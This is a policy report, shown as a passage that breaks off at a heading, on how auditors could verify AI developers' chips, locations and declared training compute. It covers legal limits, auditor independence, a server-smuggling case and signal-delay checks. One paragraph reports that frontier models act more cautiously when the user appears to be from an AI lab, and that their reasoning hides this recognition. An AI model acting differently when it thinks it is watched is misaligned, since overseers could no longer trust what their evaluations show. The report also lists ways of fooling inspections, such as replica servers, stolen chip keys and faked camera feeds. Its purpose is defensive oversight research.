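Congress could give inspectors a right of entry by law, but the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches would limit how they used it. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business whose owner had turned them away. They could get one by showing that a neutral inspection plan had selected the site, without evidence of a violation. The Court lets inspectors enter a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, without a warrant. It refused to add hotels to that group in 2015, and data centers have no long history of close regulation either. An inspection law would probably be safest with a quick warrant procedure and a published method for choosing sites.

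A regulator might instead order compute providers to report on their customers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines how far such an order could go. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, and it restricts private companies only when they act as the government's agents. For example, federal law requires Google to report images of child sexual abuse that it finds, but does not require it to search for them. An appeals court therefore held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned its customers' files.

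Lu expects courts to treat compute providers the same way. A provider that reports large training runs it already knows about would probably remain a private party. If a law required it to search customers' training data, it would probably become a government agent. The same question might arise for an auditor that developers must hire by law, at least if the auditor examined the data of third parties who had not consented.

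Constitutional protection also depends on the kind of information. People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for facts they voluntarily give to a business, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu concludes that usage logs and the amount of computing power a customer bought are probably unprotected for this reason. Encrypted training data is probably protected. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to stop the provider from reading data even during processing.

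Courts have not settled this question for data in the cloud. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Others reply that an encryption key is more like the key to a locked container, since it keeps people out and nobody can guess it. Lu thinks recent Supreme Court decisions about mobile phones favour stronger protection for digital data.

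The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts usually accept orders to disclose commercial information if it is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. A report that a customer used 5,000 chips for 60 days would probably qualify, but a provider's opinion on whether the customer's model could help hackers might not, because the provider would have to make a judgment, possibly without being able to see the data.

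Lu also argues that forcing providers to build a way around their own encryption would be compelled speech, since they would have to write code that contradicts their public promises. Courts have treated some encryption software as protected expression. The best-known dispute, over the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple unlock a gunman's iPhone, ended without a ruling when the FBI got in by other means. Several commentators think purely functional code is not speech. This argument is weaker than Lu's argument about searches, because a company could describe almost any product feature as an expression of its values.

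If Lu is broadly right, a US auditor would face little constitutional difficulty in obtaining the records needed to estimate a developer's training compute. To find out whether the developer used prohibited data, the auditor would usually need the developer's consent, a warrant, or a method of checking that doesn't reveal the data. Lu accepts that the information easiest to collect lawfully may reveal less about the risk.

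### Contracts and licence conditions

Consent avoids most of these problems, and companies can give it by contract. US courts disagree about whether a customer consents to a search by accepting a provider's standard terms. One judge distinguished a policy that mentioned law enforcement only in passing from one that clearly warned users the provider would actively assist it. Lu reviewed the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and found that all three left customers in control of their data, and none included notice that the provider would monitor content for law enforcement. A provider that wanted to support audits would need a specific clause, preferably one the customer signed separately.

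A useful contract between a developer and a compute provider would let the auditor enter the building, count the chips, interview technicians and copy usage records. It would also bind any subcontractor that owned the building or maintained the equipment. The parties would need to sign it before training began, because a provider has little reason to accept new duties after the customer has paid and left.

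A contract can also allow inspections where a regulator has no authority. Merrow's provider in the second country could agree to admit a private auditor, perhaps a local firm if foreign inspectors were unwelcome. But a contract cannot override that country's law. For example, Chinese authorities kept US inspectors from fully examining accounting firms, even though the firms' clients had strong commercial reasons to cooperate. If the provider broke its promise, Merrow could sue for damages, but that would not recreate the missed inspection.

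Governments can make inspectors' access a condition of something a company wants, as a deployment condition does with sales. Subsidies, government contracts, chip export licences and planning permission for data centers could include a similar clause. US courts sometimes strike down conditions that make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. A condition that let inspectors count chips and read usage logs would be easier to defend than one that let them open every customer's files.

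### Competence and access

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. A hardware audit also needs people who can inspect servers, read power meters and interpret network logs, but an auditor could meet Illinois's competence rule without employing any of them.

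Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Here, those people would be the engineers who scheduled the training run and the technicians who looked after the chips. The Illinois Act provides for access to materials but does not mention interviews.

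Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Chiodo objected that evaluators who share an office and go out for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators regularly would reduce this risk, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

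They also disagreed with Amodei about redactions. Anthropic would be able to withhold security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to withhold information defeats the purpose. This is a serious problem for a hardware audit, because companies may regard the number of chips and the layout of a cluster as both proprietary and security-sensitive. One solution would be to let a developer withhold measurements from the public, but never the auditor's conclusion, and to give the regulator the full report.

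Krywko also gives a reason not to rely entirely on testing the finished model. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to be more cautious with people from AI labs. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the user. Chip counts and power readings do not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

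### Pay and independence

Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. California's criteria for approved organisations must also address the risk of such conflicts of interest. The developer may pay a reasonable market rate that does not depend on the findings, but it must have no control over the auditor's conclusions.

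The developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again. An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests that this can make audits less truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Lawmakers could charge AI developers a fee and have the regulator assign auditors in the same way, although so few firms are qualified that the assignment would not be very random at first.

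Auditors may depend on developers for more than their fees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Stan, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A ban on fees tied to results would not prevent such an arrangement. A public fund could pay for the credits, but METR might still have needed OpenAI's cooperation to examine the company's systems.

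Large developers can afford the audits. An audit at the upper levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe might cost several million dollars a year, which would be less than 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. A small developer might be unable to afford that, so extending the duty to smaller companies would probably require cheaper audits or public money.

### The Accord's missing standard for auditors

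Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, makes the most direct criticism of the Accord. She points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the agreement does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from such rules, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the agreement.

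The software industry's case against SB 813 is a partial, though unintended, reply to Desai. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that BSA, a trade association, called a California framework for auditors premature because the state would be creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. A government that sets auditors' qualifications too early could exclude people with useful new skills and favour established firms such as Schellman. OpenAI, which would be among the companies audited, nevertheless supported both California laws.

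The argument for waiting is stronger for technical methods than for conflicts of interest. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a training run, but accountants have long had rules against auditing a company in which they own shares. Illinois wrote basic rules on ownership and fees in a few sentences, and the Accord's signatories could adopt the same rules before they hire anyone.

### Checking and punishing auditors

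An auditor that loses nothing by approving a dishonest developer has little reason to look closely. But if it could be sued for all the harm a model caused, it might refuse the work or charge fees that mostly cover insurance. SB 813 takes a middle course on developers' liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard counts as evidence but does not settle the case, so a developer that passes can still be held liable. Lawmakers could treat auditors similarly, making them liable for reckless or dishonest reports but not for every violation they miss.

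Reputation is another incentive for auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. But an undeclared training run might never be discovered, in which case the reputation of the auditor that missed it would not suffer.

AB 1405 gives California some direct control over auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that people can report misconduct by a registered auditor to the Government Operations Agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some requirements, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. In August 2025, when the bill was at an earlier stage, California Senate Appropriations Committee's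 *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

Complaints will not reveal a superficial audit, because the auditor and the developer may both be content with it. The regulator would have to repeat some of the work, as the PCAOB did when it chose eight audits in China and Hong Kong and read the complete working papers. This would be difficult in Illinois, where the developer keeps the unredacted report and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy. To check a hardware audit, a regulator would also need the original measurements and sometimes a second visit while the same chips were still in place.

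## Counting the chips and confirming where they are

Once an auditor can enter Merrow's data center, the first job is to count the chips. A thousand chips beyond the 10,000 Merrow declares could supply 2.16 million chip-hours over 90 days, twice the unexplained 5% in the earlier example.

### Inspecting a site

Export controls provide a procedure that an auditor could adapt. The US government restricts where companies may send advanced AI chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how BIS or an accredited private auditor could confirm that exported chips are still where they should be. At Merrow's data center, the inspection would go like this:

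1. Before the visit, Merrow sends a list of its chips with their serial numbers, a map of the racks that hold the servers, and its shipping and receiving logs. It also names the staff who will accompany the inspectors, so that the inspectors can check their identities on arrival.
2. The inspectors choose serial numbers at random and go to the racks where the map places those chips.
3. They compare the number on each device with the list and look for signs that someone has tampered with the label.
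4. They confirm that the machine works.
5. They reconcile the count with sales and shipping records, photograph the equipment, and report any discrepancies.

If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, the probability that a random check of n chips finds at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Inspectors who check 60 chips have about a 95% chance of noticing if 5% are missing. They would have to check about 300 for the same chance of noticing if 1% are missing. Both figures hold only if the inspectors can recognise a fake.

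An export inspector mainly looks for chips that have left. An auditor enforcing a safety rule also has to look for chips that Merrow never listed. Accountants checking a warehouse trace some items from the books to the shelves and others from the shelves to the books. The auditor should likewise pick machines on the floor and look them up in Merrow's list, and walk through the whole building, including rooms missing from the map.

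The records for the last step are incomplete. BIS knows the quantities on export licence applications and shipping declarations, but these show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are on site today. Its general rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs. Only the foreign data centers it has approved in advance, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep them and report every six months.

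Chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, Merrow would replace about 45 of its 10,000 chips a year. If it reported 400 failures in a year, the auditor could ask to see the dead chips or the paperwork for their return.

Tracing a chip back to the factory is harder. Nvidia's chips often pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller, any of which might be abroad, before they reach a data center. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as weak on their own because people can forge documents. They think such checks are most useful for confirming that US companies are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

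### The replica servers

A criminal case shows why inspectors need to see the machines running. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed its business in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and concealed that the real customers were in China.

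Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposedly storing the real servers. Supermicro's compliance team audited one of the warehouses in August 2025. Sun and another broker then allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection by putting serial-number stickers on them and repacking them in the manufacturer's boxes. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded them.

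According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

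Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The company is not a defendant.

If the allegations are true, an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels could have recorded thousands of servers that did not exist. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen the equipment and attestation to confirm it. For attestation, the inspector starts up a few randomly chosen servers and sends each chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The inspector should connect to the machine directly, because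 a reply that arrives over a network could come from a chip somewhere else. A short test calculation can then show whether the chip runs at its normal speed.

Chips in storage have no power, so the inspector would have to take a few to a test bench. The auditor can also ask whether the buyer has anywhere to run all the chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips would need about 12.5 megawatts, plus cooling. A buyer could fake a lease for the space, but the electricity company would have no record of a connection that size.

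### Inspecting without a visit

Site visits are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and suspicious findings. The table gives their ratings of visits and four cheaper methods. These ratings are judgments, since nobody has tested the methods against people trying to cheat.

| Method | Main costs | Intrusiveness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Travel and inspectors' time | High | High |
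| Fixed video cameras | Buying and installing secure cameras | Moderate, during installation | Medium |
| Video walkthrough directed by the auditor | Staff time at both ends | Moderate | Medium |
| Random request to return a chip | A chip registry, secure storage and trained staff | Moderate | High |
| Signal-delay check | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Low | High |

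Fixed cameras can show chips leaving between visits. The IAEA already watches nuclear material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key, each placed in view of another. They worry most that an operator could replace the live picture with AI-generated video. Nuclear inspectors have combined cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around a guarded object, so a cheat would have to fool both at once.

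In a walkthrough, a Merrow employee carries the camera and the auditor gives directions, such as to turn left, open a particular server or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Unpredictable requests make it harder to prepare false footage. But the auditor sees the building for only an hour or so, and a camera held by Merrow's employee is a poor way to discover a room that Merrow has not mentioned.

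For a return request, BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would examine the chip and send it back. This avoids the problem of staged warehouses, since staff can take their time testing the chip.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the requests would add little to the repairs data centers already make, which is true if BIS samples from a whole country. Operators in a country with a million chips would already replace about 4,500 a year, so 60 more would make little difference. But if the auditor wanted a 95% chance of noticing if 5% of Merrow's chips were gone, the same 60 requests would more than double the company's usual 45 replacements a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest lending the owner a spare while its chip is away.

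Meeting the deadline also shows only that the chip was close enough to arrive in time. The deadline works against smuggling to a distant country, but Merrow could meet it with a chip from an undeclared building across town.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip's location can also be checked over the internet. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server can be at most

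d ≤ vt/2

where t is the time for the round trip and v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Suppose the round trip takes 2 milliseconds. The signal had at most 1 millisecond to travel each way, and light covers about 300 km in that time in a vacuum. In optical fibre, light travels about a third more slowly, so the limit falls to about 200 km. The auditor should use the larger figure unless it knows that the whole route is fibre, because radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

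The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables take indirect routes, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the vacuum limit. Using several landmarks can narrow down the location, since the chip must be within the limit for each of them.

An operator can delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private cables could make a chip seem closer than it is. This could mislead a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not one that bases its limit on the speed of light, since no cable can carry a signal faster than that. A cheat could still get around the limit by taking over a landmark server, or by stealing the chip's secret key so that another machine can answer from a permitted place. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting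 that key the main security problem.

Given these weaknesses, the table's "high" rating looks generous. Avellar and Grunewald reserve it for methods that even well-resourced, state-linked buyers would struggle to evade, and those buyers are the most likely to be able to extract a key.

The accuracy depends largely on how close the nearest landmark is. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Timing alone could prove that a chip is within 32 km of a single server only if the reply came back within about 0.2 milliseconds, or 0.3 if the whole route is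 fibre.

Export officials often need much less precision. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 km away and cannot be in mainland China. An auditor of accessible hardware usually needs to know which building a chip is in. Two data centers can be less than 32 km apart when only one is open to inspectors, and near Singapore's border with Malaysia they can be in different countries. A signal check could warn the auditor that one of Merrow's chips had moved a long way, but someone would still have to visit to confirm that the rest were in the right building.

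The method also works only for chips that are switched on and connected. A chip in a shipping container or a warehouse cannot respond, so an auditor needs a rule for how long a chip may go without responding before the owner has to present it for inspection.

### Nvidia's location tool

Nvidia has built optional location software based on this idea. As of late 2025, it had shown the software privately but had not released it. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* quotes an Nvidia official who expected the software to be as accurate as other internet-based services, which is a loose standard.

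On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, about as many as a developer might use for one very large training run. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say what would happen to providers that refused. It also reports that the attestation feature works only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older chips would need another kind of check. The requirement also would not apply to developers that use their own chips, such as Merrow.

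Providers may accept the tool if it helps them buy chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, said his company would install it if that helped customers get approval. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips but leave the choice of technique open.

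### Looking for undeclared sites

All these methods start from a list of chips or buildings. To find what is missing from the list, an auditor can search for hidden data centers or try to account for every chip that manufacturers have sold. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking the chips because only a few companies make them, and because they expect secret data centers to be hard to detect, especially if a developer splits a training run between several.

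Rough arithmetic supports them. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a realistic rate for an H100, about 3,200 chips could reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Their servers would draw about 4 megawatts. The largest AI data centers draw hundreds of megawatts, so a run big enough to trigger the EU's rules could fit in a far smaller site. Smaller runs are even harder to find. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the example of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, roughly the consumption of 125 American homes.

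Satellite photographs can reveal a very large data center during construction and later show its cooling equipment and electrical substation, and infrared images can reveal its heat. A 4-megawatt site might look like any other industrial building, and neither kind of image would show what the computers inside were doing. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for finding large clusters, but not for distinguishing AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

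Electricity companies know who has asked for a large connection. An auditor with access to their records could compare every connection above a few megawatts with the list of declared data centers. Most of the connections that don't match the list would be factories and other ordinary businesses, which a planning document or a short visit could confirm. A data center that generated its own electricity might not appear in the records.

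Outsiders can locate only a small part of the world's AI computing. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues used public reports to list about 500 AI supercomputers, which they estimated accounted for 10% to 20% of the total performance of such systems worldwide. Much of the rest probably belongs to well-known companies that publish little about what is in their buildings, but a government could order them to report it.

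Purchase records would help most with the remainder. Suppose chip makers had sold a million chips in a country and the auditor had located 950,000. The missing 50,000 would be enough for about 15 separate training runs at the EU threshold in 90 days. Some would be broken, in transit or in warehouses, and the auditor would have to find out how many. A central registry of serial numbers and owners, which Avellar and Grunewald propose, would make this easier. They doubt that every foreign government would cooperate, and a registry would still miss smuggled chips unless someone noticed that the chips had left their registered sites.

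People who work on a hidden site, such as electricians, builders and delivery drivers, can reveal what the records omit, even if they know nothing about the model. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and both have strong precedents in other kinds of verification.

A reward might also help. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, an informant would get at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation under the state AI laws. That may be too little for an engineer who expects to lose a well-paid career, so lawmakers might need to fund rewards separately.

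### What the export bureau can afford

BIS has more experience checking AI chips abroad than a new auditor would, but its resources are limited. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which has to cover export controls on many products besides AI chips. By comparison, prosecutors allege that the defendants in the replica-server case sent $510 million worth of servers to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Avellar and Grunewald describe the bureau's technology as outdated and think that even the requested budget would leave it short of resources.

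BIS's workload is also growing. Martin reports that under rules BIS issued in November 2026, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Someone has to review those applications, and the licences will have little effect unless someone also checks where the chips end up.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore want private companies to do more of the work. Signal checks would run continuously, anomalies would lead to video inspections, and BIS would send people only to the riskiest sites. Even by their highest estimate, the landmark servers would cost less than 3% of the bureau's requested budget each year. They expect chip makers to set up the network. They also suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, but no such accreditation system exists yet.

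Even a much larger BIS would not have all the records an auditor needs to enforce a coverage rule or a deployment condition, because the bureau's records concern chips that leave the United States. If Merrow were an American company training models at home, most of its chips might never appear in those records, and the auditor would need a separate law requiring chip makers and operators to report domestic sales.

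## Checking the declared amount of training compute

Once inspectors have counted Merrow's chips, the auditor can check whether Merrow's declared training compute is plausible. This is the least intrusive audit of a training run because the auditor compares the declared figure with other records and does not need to read the training data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing power as something outsiders could verify today or in the near future.

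### Two estimates of the same run

One estimate uses the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put it at 20% to 60% for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier calculations to finish.

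The other estimate applies the earlier formula, C ≈ 6NT, to the model's active weights (parameters) and training tokens. In a standard dense transformer, every weight is active for every token. A model with 400 billion weights that used only 40 billion for each token would need about a tenth of the compute of a dense model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens.

Suppose Merrow has expanded its data center to 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of an H100. It trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The run takes 60 days at 40% utilisation.

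- From the hardware: 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- From the model: 6 × 400 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Real estimates rarely agree so well. Erben and colleagues compared estimates for 23 models whose developers had published enough information, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. The simplicity of the model formula is not the main cause of these differences. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

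The hardware estimate is more prone to error. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an auditor who assumes the wrong format can double or halve the result. When chips have run jobs in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, which may overestimate the total.

They would take the geometric mean of the two estimates, although the annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean. The choice can matter near a threshold. Estimates of 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP have a geometric mean of 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the EU threshold, and a harmonic mean of 0.99 × 10²⁵, just below it.

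### A false figure that passes

Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, along with estimates that contradict other information from the developer. If Merrow declared its run as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure would be too low by a factor of only 4.6, but it would put the model below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's extra safety duties begin.

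Comparing the estimates helps only if at least one of them is true. If Merrow gave correct hardware figures but understated its training tokens, the hardware-based estimate would be 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the token-based estimate would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gap would be less than tenfold, but the geometric mean of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still be above the threshold. If Merrow falsified both the hardware figures and the token count, the two estimates could agree perfectly. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect fraudulent reporting and that direct verification would require access to the hardware.

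The auditor could use a narrower margin. Honest estimates seldom differ by more than a factor of two, so a threefold gap would justify asking questions. But if Merrow declared a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 9 × 10²⁴, the declared figure would be too low by a factor of only 1.7, which ordinary estimation error could explain.

An independent chip count is more useful. If the auditor knows that 20,000 chips worked on the model for 60 days, the chips could in theory have performed at most 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Merrow's declared figure would then imply a utilisation of less than 9%, under half the lowest rate in the usual range. If Merrow says the chips reached 40% utilisation, the declared run should have taken 13 days, and the auditor can ask what the chips were doing for the other 47.

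### Records that narrow the margin

The table compares what other records would contain for the real 60-day run and for a 13-day run that matched the declaration. The electricity figures are based on a draw of 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server and exclude cooling.

| Record | 60-day run | 13-day run | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity readings | 36,000 megawatt-hours | 7,800 megawatt-hours | Whether the chips were training or serving customers |
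| Invoices, if Merrow rented the chips | 28.8 million chip-hours | 6.2 million chip-hours | What the customer did with the chips |
| Job logs | One job on 20,000 chips for 60 days | The same job for 13 days | Whether the logs are complete and genuine |

Erben and colleagues suggest using energy consumption to work out how many hours the chips ran. The EU AI Act requires developers to document their energy consumption but allows them to estimate it. If Merrow declared a false amount of compute and calculated its energy use from that, the energy figure would be false too. The auditor should therefore get the readings from the electricity company, preferably for each day, because a monthly total could include energy the chips used after the training run ended.

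Invoices are useful because another company issued them, and a later section covers the records that compute providers hold. For a developer that owns its chips, job logs are the most informative record, because they can show when each job started and stopped and how many chips it used. The logs for a very large run are unwieldy because some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the whole cluster. Averages are easier to read, but they could hide a second job on some of the chips. The auditor also needs an outside check on the logs, such as the measurements of electric current in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

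An auditor estimating compute from the model instead of the hardware can count the parameters if they have access to the weights. The number of training tokens is harder to confirm without a training record, and developers may regard both numbers as trade secrets. This is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate for regulation.

The auditor can also test the finished model. More training compute generally makes a model better at predicting text, and models that predict text better tend to score higher on standard tests. If a model performs much better than its declared compute suggests, the auditor has reason to investigate. But better data or algorithms could also explain a high score, so the score alone doesn't prove that the declaration is false.

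The Commission can ask for these records even if Merrow claims to be below the threshold, because the documentation duty requires developers of the general-purpose models it covers to record their training compute.

### What to include in the total

An honest developer also has to decide which computation to count. Erben and colleagues count anything that directly updates the weights of the deployed model, and anything that creates training inputs specific to the model's current state. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total. If a developer also left those activities out of its declared figure, it could declare a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as about 9.6 × 10²⁴.

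**Failed runs.** Discarded experiments do not count under this rule, because they do not change the final weights, but the hardware estimate includes them unless the developer subtracts them. Suppose Merrow trains for 45 days, dislikes the result, returns to the weights it saved on day 30, and trains for another 30 days. The chips have run for 75 days, of which 60 count. The auditor would need the job logs and saved weights to confirm that Merrow abandoned the other 15 days. Hardware faults matter much less, since failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

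Developers often train a model on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has generated. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation that produced this text from the training total, because a developer can store the text and reuse it for other models. However, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward the total.

Generating training data can take much more computation than training on it if the developer discards most of what it generates. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. If a developer keeps one in ten generated answers, producing the data takes about three times as much computation as training a model of the same size on it. If it keeps one in a hundred, the figure is about 33 times.

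A developer that buys synthetic data may not know how much computation was used to generate it, and it may have been generated on computers the auditor cannot access. A deployment condition that requires all training to be done on accessible hardware must therefore specify whether generating data counts as training.

In **distillation**, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's inference but not the compute used to train it. Suppose Merrow uses its 400-billion-parameter model to train a 40-billion-parameter student on 5 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and running the teacher takes 4 × 10²⁴. The declared total would be 5.2 × 10²⁴, about half the EU threshold, although the teacher took 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the student learned from reusable text that the teacher had generated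 earlier, only the 1.2 × 10²⁴ would count.

**Continuous updating.** Some developers may keep updating the same model instead of training new ones in separate runs. If a model starts at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each weekly update adds 2 × 10²³, it reaches the EU threshold after 20 weeks without any large run for an auditor to notice. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer should notify the regulator when it commits to a training programme it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. If one company continued training another's model, the auditor would also need to know how much compute the first company had used.

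**Combined models.** A developer can also join several trained models into one. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, so ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP. They reason that combining existing models does not necessarily create new abilities, but concede that a developer could use this rule to hide computation, though they had no evidence that anyone was doing so. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examine the wider problem of developers splitting or altering their workloads to avoid regulation. They are fairly optimistic about detecting it, at least with information that cloud providers could realistically collect.

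### Why reinforcement learning is hard to count

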